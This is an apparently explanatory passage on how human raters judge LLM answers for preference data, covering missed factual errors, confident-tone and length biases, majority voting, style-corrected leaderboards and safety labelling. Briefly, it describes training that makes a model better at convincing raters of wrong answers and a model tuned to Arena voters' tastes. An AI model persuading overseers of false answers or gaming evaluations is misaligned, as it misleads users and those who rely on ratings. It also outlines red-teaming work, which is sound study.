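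Workers may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't mind them or because they didn't notice them. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations. It relied on error marks from other crowd workers, who missed most factual errors, and a regression usually underestimates the effect of a variable measured this poorly.

Factual errors also produced the least agreement. For 200 pairs, the researchers collected five sets of marks and measured agreement with a statistic called AC1, which is 1 when raters always agree. AC1 ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Raters can recognize a refusal just by reading it, but finding a factual error takes research. AC1 tends to be higher than kappa when most labels are the same, so these figures are not comparable with the kappas from machine translation.

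In another test, the researchers planted pairs in which one answer had been written for a different prompt. Workers rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, which shows that nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though neither depends on the prompt. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

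The researchers suspect that workers form an overall impression first and let it influence their other judgements. If so, an accuracy label may partly reflect which answer the worker liked.

### Confident wrong answers

Tone has a similar effect. In a second experiment with 1,500 answers, Hosking and colleagues told the models either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Workers could not see these instructions. Because the instructions might change how many mistakes the models actually made, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

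The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instruction.

| Tone | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Unfaithful to request: workers | Unfaithful to request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
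| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Of the three tones, the researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers and the fewest in the cautious ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The workers reported the opposite order. Workers comparing a cautious answer with an assertive one could therefore easily give the wrong accuracy label.

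The researchers' figures are rough. Their 300 answers covered five styles, or about 60 per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers also describe their own checks as not strictly unbiased. The workers' figures may be too low partly because each answer received its raters' majority verdict, so errors that only one rater found were not counted. But these problems are unlikely to fully explain why workers missed such a large share of the errors in assertive answers.

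Complex language misled workers less. They reported factual errors in 5.1% of simply worded answers and 4.4% of complex ones, while the researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively.

Workers also tended to prefer confident answers. A third group rated the answers for assertiveness, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. The correlation for complexity was 0.53. These correlations don't establish causation, since a good answer may sound confident because it has something definite to say. Answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality ratings, but many were refusals, which users have good reason to dislike.

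The researchers asked workers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. However, they paid £0.60 per pair for marking errors, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. That implies the median worker took less than three minutes to read a prompt and two answers and check both for several types of error, which is too little time to verify a dozen claims.

Raters miss errors even when both answers have the same tone. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had one model write two answers to each of 100 factual prompts, then changed one to three details, such as names, dates or numbers, in one answer of each pair. In one pair, the less accurate answer says the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys instead of eight. Three non-expert raters called 18% of pairs ties on average. They picked the more accurate answer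 in 77% of the remaining pairs, or about 63% of all pairs.

Other studies suggest the same. In an experiment with several kinds of planted error, raters penalized bad grammar more than false statements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with a web-connected AI grader on 75% of claims, and that when staff inspected the disagreements, they found the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

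Citations can mislead raters too. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from models that search the web and favoured those with more citations. Citations that did not support the claim beside them helped an answer almost as much (a coefficient of 0.27) as ones that did (0.29).

Researchers judging answers in their own field are harder to impress with citations. Those who voted in *SciArena* (2025) preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons and found that having more citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning. The voters had access to the cited papers, which probably helped them judge the citations. Crowd workers should open a citation before crediting an answer for it.

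### Why a majority vote can make things worse

Developers often deal with unreliable raters by asking several people and taking the majority verdict. An invented example shows when this fails. Suppose a correct answer sounds hesitant and a wrong one sounds confident. Of the raters, 30% check the facts and pick the correct answer. The rest go by impression and pick the confident wrong answer 60% of the time. The correct answer's share of the votes is then

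p = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

If five raters vote independently, the chance that at least three of them pick the correct answer is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is 65% when p is 0.58. If only 10% of raters check, the correct answer wins 46% of votes, and a majority of five picks it only 43% of the time. Larger groups widen the gap:

| Raters who check | One rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
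|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 10% | 46% | 43% | 21% |
| 30% | 58% | 65% | 95% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | over 99% |

Adding raters reduces random error but amplifies any bias that most of them share. In this example, if fewer than one rater in six checks the facts, collecting more votes per pair makes the labels worse. The labels also look more trustworthy because more people voted on them. Training on such labels can make a model better at convincing raters that wrong answers are right.

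Real raters also make some of the same mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 crowd workers to research individual sentences from answers by Google's chatbot. The workers judged about 25 sentences an hour. Their verdicts matched those of trained fact-checkers 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among five or six workers raised this to 80.6%. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that some sentences misled many workers.

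A majority vote helped here because most workers were right more often than not. A developer can test whether this holds for a particular task by including pairs in which the more confident answer is false. If fewer than half of the workers pick the correct answer, the developer needs to change how workers check answers before paying for more votes.

### Helping raters to check

Hosking and colleagues told workers to look things up, but the workers' error counts were still inaccurate. A stricter rule would require a link and a quoted passage with every accuracy verdict, so that a supervisor can confirm the verdict without repeating the search. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims with the passages the original annotators had recorded. All the labels matched for 94% of the claims.

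Agreement was lower in two studies without such passages. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students independently judged 200 claims and agreed on 73%. The two annotators in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) could use only the evidence supplied. They agreed on 78% of claims with one set of evidence and 82% with another set, which came from Wikipedia.

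The studies used different claims, so recorded passages may not explain the whole difference. A passage chosen to justify a verdict also makes that verdict easy to accept, so a supervisor should sometimes search for contrary evidence instead of only reading the link.

Asking workers about accuracy before asking for their overall preference should make factual errors count for more, at no extra cost. The workers who marked errors for Hosking and colleagues also gave each answer an overall rating. Their ratings were more closely related to almost every type of error than the ratings of workers who had never seen the list of error types.

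Jain and colleagues tested several ways of helping raters with an AI fact-checker that searches the web. They gave each group of workers a different part of the fact-checker's output and compared the groups' verdicts on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest.

| What raters saw | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% |
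| Search results, quotes, and the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" | 64.9% |

Only the search results with quotes produced a statistically significant improvement. On sentences that the AI had judged correctly, the quotes raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences that it had misjudged, raters who saw the quotes did no worse than those without help. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but they repeated its mistakes on those it had misjudged. A rating interface should therefore show raters the evidence without the AI's verdicts.

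The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of workers, accuracy without help on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Practice probably explains the improvement, although weaker raters may also have dropped out.

Bonuses improved accuracy less than experience did. When the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of verdicts right, accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Keeping experienced raters therefore looks like a better use of money than paying bonuses for accuracy, at least for raters who already have time to search.

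**"Cannot judge" options.** Even a careful rater will sometimes find no evidence either way. In the Japanese data, nearly all the claims came with web pages to consult, but 29% of claims still lacked enough information after three annotators had looked. Raters who can't report this have to guess, and they may pick the answer that sounds more confident. In the invented example with 10% of raters checking, if half of those who don't check choose "cannot judge", the correct answer's share of the remaining votes rises from 46% to 51%.

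*MUCH* (2025) found that a neutral label caused most of the disagreements between annotators, and used only the labels "factual" and "non-factual". Removing the neutral label raises agreement, but raters who don't know the answer then have to guess.

Much of the trouble probably comes from treating "I found nothing" as a verdict about the claim. Niwa and colleagues avoided this when combining labels. If one annotator found evidence and another reported too little information, they kept the verdict based on evidence. The same rule would suit pairwise labels, with "cannot judge" counted as an abstention rather than a tie.

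Jain and colleagues also gave raters a "can't confidently assess" option, but they asked raters to avoid it and scored it as a wrong answer, so their results can't show whether the option helps.

Butenko told crowd workers to skip questions outside their knowledge, which keeps them from guessing. However, none of these studies compared labels collected with and without such a rule.

Passing a skipped pair to a specialist does not guarantee a correct label either. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that specialists with PhD-level training correctly judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims in their own fields. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after several rounds of reviewing evidence that AI systems gathered. Specialists need sources and time as much as crowd workers do. Designers should still pass skipped pairs to specialists instead of dropping them, because a reward model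 trained without accuracy labels on difficult questions has to rely on what it learned from easy ones.

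## Judging fluency

A fluent answer is grammatical, clear, coherent and natural. Grammar here includes spelling. An answer is clear if the reader understands each sentence the first time, and coherent if each sentence follows from the one before. It is natural if a competent writer might have written it that way.

An answer can have some of these qualities without the others. "Press button two time, then wait" is clear but ungrammatical, while "I am in possession of a considerable hunger" is grammatical but unnatural. Clarity also depends on the reader. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) describe a detailed, complicated explanation of black holes written for an eight-year-old. They count it as unhelpful, but a rater could just as reasonably call it unclear, so the instructions need to specify which criterion applies.

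Projects define fluency differently, so their labels aren't interchangeable. Hosking and colleagues counted only grammar and spelling mistakes and left out ease of understanding because they thought it too subjective. Wu and Aji asked about "language", which covered clarity, coherence, grammar, syntax and tone. ELOQUENT's raters chose the more human-like answer.

### Why fluency rarely decides a comparison

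Fluency was one of the two main criteria for judging machine translation when systems often produced garbled sentences. Today's language models learn by predicting the next word in human-written text. They write grammatically long before they get facts right reliably, because every sentence of that text is an example of grammar, while a particular fact may appear only a few times.

Hosking and colleagues (2023) found fluency errors in under 1% of answers, so they dropped fluency from their second experiment. At that rate, at most 200 of 10,000 comparisons would pair an answer that has a fluency error with one that doesn't.

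Raters can still find differences if fluency is defined broadly enough. ELOQUENT's raters picked a winner on naturalness in more than half of the English pairs. But Butenko recalls early discussions about where "human-like" ends and "too human-like" begins. Stock AI phrases also counted against an answer, so some of the naturalness labels show little about how well the answer reads.

It is still worth asking raters about fluency when they compare small models, translations or answers in languages with little training text. In other cases, a pilot can show whether the question is useful. If two raters working separately pick the same winner in only a handful of 100 pairs, the time is better used for judging accuracy.

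### An experiment with deliberately flawed answers

Wu and Aji tested how raters weigh language errors against false statements and short answers. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, from a widely used set of 80. They left out maths, coding, estimation and creative writing, which are harder to judge or more subjective.

GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer to each question, each in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One kind was correct. Three contained false statements (one minor, several minor or several major). The other two had no factual errors but imitated learners of English, one with an advanced learner's spelling mistakes and the other with an intermediate learner's bad grammar. The researchers checked every answer by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

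Many of the flaws are easy to see. One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. An intermediate learner's answer begins "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation".

Pairing every kind of answer with every other kind, for all 40 questions and in both orders, makes 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers judged these, about 14 each. A second group of 20 people judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji call this group experts because each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions. GPT-4 and another AI model, Claude-1, also judged the answers.

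The table gives the Elo ratings and the win rates they imply for the correct 100-word answer. The other answers are also about 100 words long, except the one marked as short.

| Kind of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating | Correct answer wins: crowd | Correct answer wins: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | – | – |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 67% | 68% |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 52% | 54% |
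| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 61% | 58% |

Crowd workers rated answers with several major errors above correct but short ones, 1025 to 970. Experts rated the short correct answers higher, 1029 to 892. In a direct comparison, crowd workers would prefer the short correct answer 42% of the time, and experts would prefer it 69% of the time.

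The results for grammar are weaker than Wu and Aji suggest when they report that judges favoured answers with factual errors over ungrammatical ones. Crowd workers' ratings put answers with major factual errors and ungrammatical answers only ten points apart, a 51% win rate that could easily be chance. Experts strongly preferred the ungrammatical answer, which had a 78% win rate. GPT-4 did favour the answer with major errors, which had a 63% chance of beating the ungrammatical one.

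These win rates count a tie as half a win, and people often chose ties. For example, if 40% of comparisons between the correct answer and the one with major errors were ties, a 59% win rate would mean that the correct answer won about 39% and lost about 21%.

The expert figures are also much less certain than the crowd's. The crowd compared each pair of kinds 80 times, but the experts did so only about three times, so the 83% depends mostly on how both kinds did against others. With about 33 comparisons per kind, an expert rating could easily be off by 50 points. Each kind's rating started at 1000 and moved by at most 32 points per comparison, so the experts' ratings may not have spread out fully.

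The crowd workers may have been careless rather than indifferent to truth. Wu and Aji accepted only workers who had completed over 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%, and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting, but most people need nearly a minute to read two 100-word answers. The crowd's choices agreed with the experts' barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08). The experiment is good evidence that approval ratings and a short delay don't ensure careful work, but weaker evidence about what attentive non-experts prefer.

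Wu and Aji also contradict themselves about answer order. In their introduction they describe crowd workers as almost unbiased, but in their analysis they report that these workers clearly favoured the first answer. Both times they say that experts leaned towards the second. The crowd workers judged every pair in both orders, so a preference for one position wouldn't have favoured any kind of answer.

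### Asking about language separately

Wu and Aji then repeated the experiment with separate questions on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 much better at judging facts. On the single overall question, it had rated answers with several minor errors above correct but short ones, 1206 to 1096. When asked only about accuracy, it rated the short correct answers higher, 1158 to 993.

Part of that change is expected because the question was different, and a longer answer with a few small mistakes may be more useful overall. But the way the researchers asked also mattered. When GPT-4 judged all three criteria in one prompt, it rated answers with one minor error as more accurate than correct but short ones. When each criterion had a separate prompt, it rated the correct answers as more accurate.

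Crowd workers did not improve. On accuracy, they rated short answers with major errors (955) almost the same as short correct ones (963). But they answered all three questions on one screen, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better judging one criterion at a time.

Crowd workers also barely noticed bad language, even when asked about it. The correct answer's expected win rate against the intermediate learner's answer was 56% when crowd workers judged the language, 66% when experts did and 99% when GPT-4 did.

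Experts let factual errors affect their judgments of language. They gave answers with major factual errors a language score of 1010, close to the 992 for ungrammatical answers and well below the 1109 for correct ones. GPT-4 wrote both the correct and the false answers without planted language mistakes, so much of the gap probably reflects the experts' overall impression, though some of the false answers are silly enough that a rater might fairly object to their tone. A confident tone can similarly affect judgments of accuracy.

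### Length and formatting

Length affected every criterion. The next table, also calculated from Wu and Aji's ratings, shows how often the correct 100-word answer should beat the correct 50-word answer.

| Question | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 67% | 68% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 63% | 69% | 56% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 79% | 90% |
| Language | 54% | 56% | 78% |

The helpfulness figures are reasonable, because the instructions told raters to consider depth. The accuracy figures are harder to defend. They should be close to 50%, since neither answer contains an error, but crowd workers and experts both judged the longer answer more accurate.

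In Wu and Aji's study, halving an answer's length lowered its rating by an average of 154 points among experts and 93 among crowd workers. This suggests that experts were more biased towards length than crowd workers, although Wu and Aji describe experts as the least biased judges.

Larger data sets show a similar preference for longer answers, and also one for formatting. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena. An AI model compared the two answers in each pair on a list of traits, such as which was longer or friendlier, and the researchers checked which traits went with winning. They scored each trait by multiplying kappa by the share of pairs in which the answers differed on that trait.

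Structured formatting scored highest, at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16. Factual correctness, as judged by the AI model, scored 0.11. For example, a trait would score 0.17 if the answers differed on it in half of the pairs and voters chose the answer with more of it in 67% of those pairs.

The same researchers compared types of rater on MultiPref, a data set in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs. Verbosity scored about 0.31 with experts, 0.37 with non-experts and 0.38 with GPT-4 Turbo. Formatting also scored lowest with experts and highest with GPT-4 Turbo. MultiPref has many more pairs than Wu and Aji's 200 expert comparisons, so it is better evidence that expertise slightly weakens the preference for longer answers.

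Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons that users of the company's chat application made during ordinary conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These figures don't show that length caused the result, since a very short answer may have left out something the user needed.

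However, surface features leave much of voters' preferences unexplained. In February 2026, the blogger ascl1u tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 Chatbot Arena votes from style alone. The predictions scored 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Formatting mattered most when the two models were otherwise evenly matched, which is also when a small bias is most likely to change a ranking.

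### Correcting leaderboards for style

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a correction for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add the difference in style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γz)))

where z is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ measures how much voters reward length. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer: z is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

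Suppose A and B are equally good, A's answers are always three times as long, and γ is 1. Then z is 0.5, and A wins 62% of the time. The ordinary formula would put A 87 Elo points ahead, while the corrected one attributes that lead to length. The method estimates γ from how results change as the difference in length varies across comparisons.

Li and colleagues also corrected for the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

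Scale AI corrects for length, Markdown formatting (a notation for headings, bold text and lists) and loading time. The table shows how some models' ranks changed.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Markdown only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
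| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote long answers and dropped in the ranking when Scale AI corrected for length. OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text and rose four places when Scale AI corrected for Markdown. With all three corrections, o3 had the same rank as with none. Correcting a leaderboard for only one feature can therefore make it misleading in a new way.

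The loading-time correction is the most doubtful. Users tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought. But a model that spends longer on a problem may also give a better answer, in which case the correction would remove some of the real difference in quality.

Length is also hard to separate from quality. Li and colleagues note that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. Their method uses votes on whatever answers the models wrote, so it can't fully isolate the effect of length. An experiment could do so by showing some voters the original answer and others a padded version.

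A correction that suits one task may not suit another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to uncorrected scores by default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, the site used the same technique to correct for two biases unrelated to style. In comparisons that interrupted an ordinary chat, voters had favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

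Developers can also tailor a model to voters' tastes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released publicly. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions on the same prompts and found that the Arena version's answers were longer, more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted in nearly every pair.

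### When a preference for length or layout is legitimate

A rater should credit extra length when the user would miss the added text. Someone learning to sew on a button may need a step that the shorter answer leaves out. A second paragraph that repeats the first adds nothing, and a long answer is worse for its length when the user asked for one sentence.

Raters should give credit for layout when it reflects the content. Numbered steps help a reader follow a recipe, and a table helps them compare three phones on price and battery life, but headings on a four-sentence answer get in the way. Raters also need to see the answer as users will. If the rating page displays Markdown properly but the finished product shows raw symbols or reads the answer aloud, raters will reward formatting that makes the product worse.

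Whether o3's plain text should count against it also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing a model for its chat window has good reason to penalize plain text, because its customers would see it too. A researcher asking which model reasons better should correct for the difference in formatting or put both answers in the same format.

Raters should credit useful length and layout under helpfulness or overall preference. Under fluency, layout should count only if it makes the text easier to follow, and under accuracy neither length nor layout should count. Designers can test whether workers follow these rules by including some pairs that match a good answer with an altered copy. If the copy adds a paragraph that only repeats earlier points, workers should prefer the original overall and rate the two as tied on accuracy. If the copy only adds unnecessary headings, they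 should also rate the two as tied on accuracy. Storing each answer's length and the number of formatting elements with the label takes little effort and lets an analyst correct for style later.

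## Judging safety

An answer can be unsafe in several ways. It can give dangerous help, such as instructions for bribing an official without leaving evidence. It can insult a person or demean a group. It can give bad advice, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. Bad advice should count against both accuracy and safety. An answer can also violate someone's privacy, for example by helping a user track a former partner.

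Projects define unsafe answers very differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked raters 16 questions about each chatbot conversation and counted it as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of them. The questions covered dangerous content, unfair bias and misinformation, but also political opinions and brand promotion. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, told annotators that a list of swear words is unsafe even when the user asks for one. Bai and colleagues left "harmful" undefined. A reported share of unsafe answers therefore means little unless the report also explains how the project defined "unsafe".

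Raters also need to know whether they are judging the answer or the prompt. Under Ji and colleagues' guidelines, raters mark a safe answer to a dangerous question as safe. This is sensible because a developer can change only the answer. Raters still have to read the prompt, because it can determine whether the answer is safe. For example, "Yes, but use twice as much" could be good advice if the question is about fertiliser, but could kill someone who asked about sleeping pills.

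Accuracy can make an answer less safe. According to the same guidelines, bomb-making instructions become more dangerous as they become more correct and complete. Raters who let a good impression on one criterion influence their judgment of another, as the workers studied by Hosking and colleagues seem to have done, will tend to misjudge safety when the more accurate answer is the more dangerous one.

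### Less harmful is not the same as acceptable

In a safety comparison, raters choose the less harmful of two answers, so the answer they prefer may still be unacceptable.

In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, the user wants to hack into a government database and steal classified information. Both answers recommend sending phishing emails and exploiting known software flaws. Annotators labelled both answers unsafe, with the same harm categories and the highest severity level, but still chose answer B as less harmful.

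In another pair, a user wants to bribe an official. Answer A explains how to hide the payment, while answer B warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Annotators chose B. A data set that stores only the chosen and rejected answers records these two pairs the same way, although only one of the chosen answers is acceptable.

An invented example shows what training can do with the hacking pair. Suppose a model gives answer A 45% of the time and answer B 45% of the time, and refuses the other 10%. The reward model learns to score B at 1 and A at −1. Nobody compared a refusal with either answer, so suppose its score ends up halfway between them, at 0. Multiplying each old probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling, as in the derivation of DPO, gives these results when β is 1:

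| Answer | Before training | Score | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (hacking advice) | 45% | −1 | 11% |
| B (hacking advice) | 45% | 1 | 82% |
| Refusal | 10% | 0 | 7% |

The model now refuses less often, although no rater preferred hacking advice to a refusal. If raters had also compared refusals with B, and the refusal's score had risen to 3, the model would refuse 59% of the time. A model can learn to refuse from comparisons only if some of them include an acceptable answer.

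Raters can use the "still not acceptable" box in the model instruction sheet to flag pairs in which neither answer is acceptable. Designers can then leave those pairs out or add an acceptable answer for raters to compare with the other two.

### How PKU-SafeRLHF labels harm

PKU-SafeRLHF contains both kinds of judgement. It has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 prompt-and-answer pairs with absolute safety labels, and 166,800 comparisons.

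Language models wrote 78% of the prompts. For each category of harm, the researchers wrote safety rules and 30 example prompts, then asked a model for new prompts that broke the rules at three levels of severity. A model also added backstories. In one, a factory owner complains about the cost of treating wastewater, then asks how to dump it.

The answers came from Llama models that the researchers had trained to follow instructions. To get two different answers to a prompt, they generated one answer and ten alternatives, then randomly picked one of the alternatives least similar to the first answer. They avoided finished chat models for other reasons, but doing so probably helped, since those models would have refused more of these requests.

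Annotators first checked each answer against 19 categories, including insults, privacy violations, drugs, cybercrime and human trafficking. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Unsafe answers also received one of three severity levels:

| Level | Typical consequences | Privacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight harm that breaks no law and needs no outside help | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details |
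| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals, possibly death, that needs official or professional help | Disclosing people's health records without permission |
| Severe | Harm to whole groups that needs national or international resources | Leaking millions of identity numbers |

Annotators then compared the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and developers can use these comparisons to train a separate scoring model for each quality. Annotators also gave a single verdict that weighed both qualities. Even when two answers had the same severity level, the guidelines required annotators to choose the safer one unless the answers were nearly identical, which is why the hacking pair has a winner.

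The severity levels depend heavily on how many people could suffer, so advice that could get one person killed may rank only as moderate. The levels are also harder to predict than the safe-or-unsafe label. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the data separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy, but it correctly identified only 47% of the answers with minor harm. Developers can probably rely on the safe-or-unsafe label more than on the exact level.

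The 28 annotators were full-time workers with experience labelling text for commercial language models, so they were not typical crowd workers. They earned about $8 to $9 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage. Before choosing labels, they saw GPT-4's suggestions and explanations. GPT-4 then checked 20% of the finished labels, and the researchers sent back any batch in which fewer than 80% passed. A human team and the researchers checked further samples.

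Workers agreed 82.3% of the time with GPT-4, 85.1% with the quality control team and 83.8% with the researchers. The project manager and the researchers agreed with each other most often, at 88.2%. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. If there were two equally common labels, 82.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.65, well above the figures for machine translation.

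The checks probably raised that agreement because annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions first. Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking experiments that people who see an AI's verdict tend to repeat its mistakes. The figures are good evidence that the team applied its rules consistently, but they don't measure how often people judging alone would agree about harm.

### Choosing prompts that provoke harm

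Ordinary prompts produce few useful safety labels. In ELOQUENT, 96% of the English pairs were tied on safety. In the Chatbot Arena conversations that Findeis and colleagues studied, the two answers differed in harmful information in only 6% of pairs. At that rate, a developer who pays for 10,000 comparisons gets about 600 that are informative about harm.

Developers pay people to provoke bad answers, a practice called red teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this with 324 US workers, 307 from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork.

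Each worker wrote a short plan of attack, then tried to get an AI assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions suggested a few topics, asked workers to keep to one topic per conversation and discouraged obvious profanity. Workers saw two answers at each turn, which gave them twice as many chances to find a problem, and chose the more harmful one. Their choices became labels for training. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

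That final rating is an absolute judgement, but it covers the whole conversation, so it does not show whether either answer in a particular pair was acceptable. It also came from the person who had just tried to make the attack succeed.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the workers' 38,961 attacks. Since the researchers did not define harm, a reward model trained on this data learns mostly what those 50 people thought was harmful. The wider group wasn't very representative either. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white and one was Hispanic. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether workers' backgrounds affected their attacks.

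Trying to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot does not reliably produce them. The 350 conversations in the main DICES set all came from people trying to make a chatbot misbehave, but experts rated more than 40% of them benign.

Red-team prompts may also differ from real misuse. Many PKU-SafeRLHF prompts openly state a criminal aim that a real criminal would have good reason to hide. A model trained only on blatant requests may learn to react to words such as "steal" and "bribe" and miss a politely disguised request for the same information. A better set would also include disguised requests, ambiguous requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

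### Whose judgement of harm

Most projects have only a few people judge each answer, which is too few to distinguish an unusual opinion from a common one. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people in the United States each judge the same 350 conversations. They removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

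Trust and safety experts also labelled the conversations. They disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of cases. In 30% of all cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe, and in 4% the reverse happened.

The experts may have noticed risks that the crowd missed, but they also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have applied stricter rules. Majority voting also contributes to the gap. If 40 of 104 people find a conversation unsafe, the majority label is "safe", which hides their objections.

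A small panel's verdict depends partly on chance. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, the majority of a random panel of five will call it unsafe 32% of the time. A developer could get opposite labels for the same conversation by hiring different people from the same population.

The evidence on ethnic groups in DICES is weaker. By one measure, Latine raters agreed with one another more than other groups did. By two others, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. The groups had only 13 to 25 members each, and the measures show how much a group's members agreed with one another, not how strictly they rated.

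In a later study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both group differences and their effect on training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness. At least two people rated each answer.

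Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Black participants rated answers 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher on it than liberals did. Ali and colleagues also tested for effects of country but list no significant ones.

These differences are smaller than they sound. The percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they most likely describe changes in the odds of a higher rating. If half of women call an answer toxic, 18% lower odds for men would mean that about 45% of men do. People within each group also disagreed a lot about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44), so recruiting equal numbers of men and women would leave most of the disagreement.

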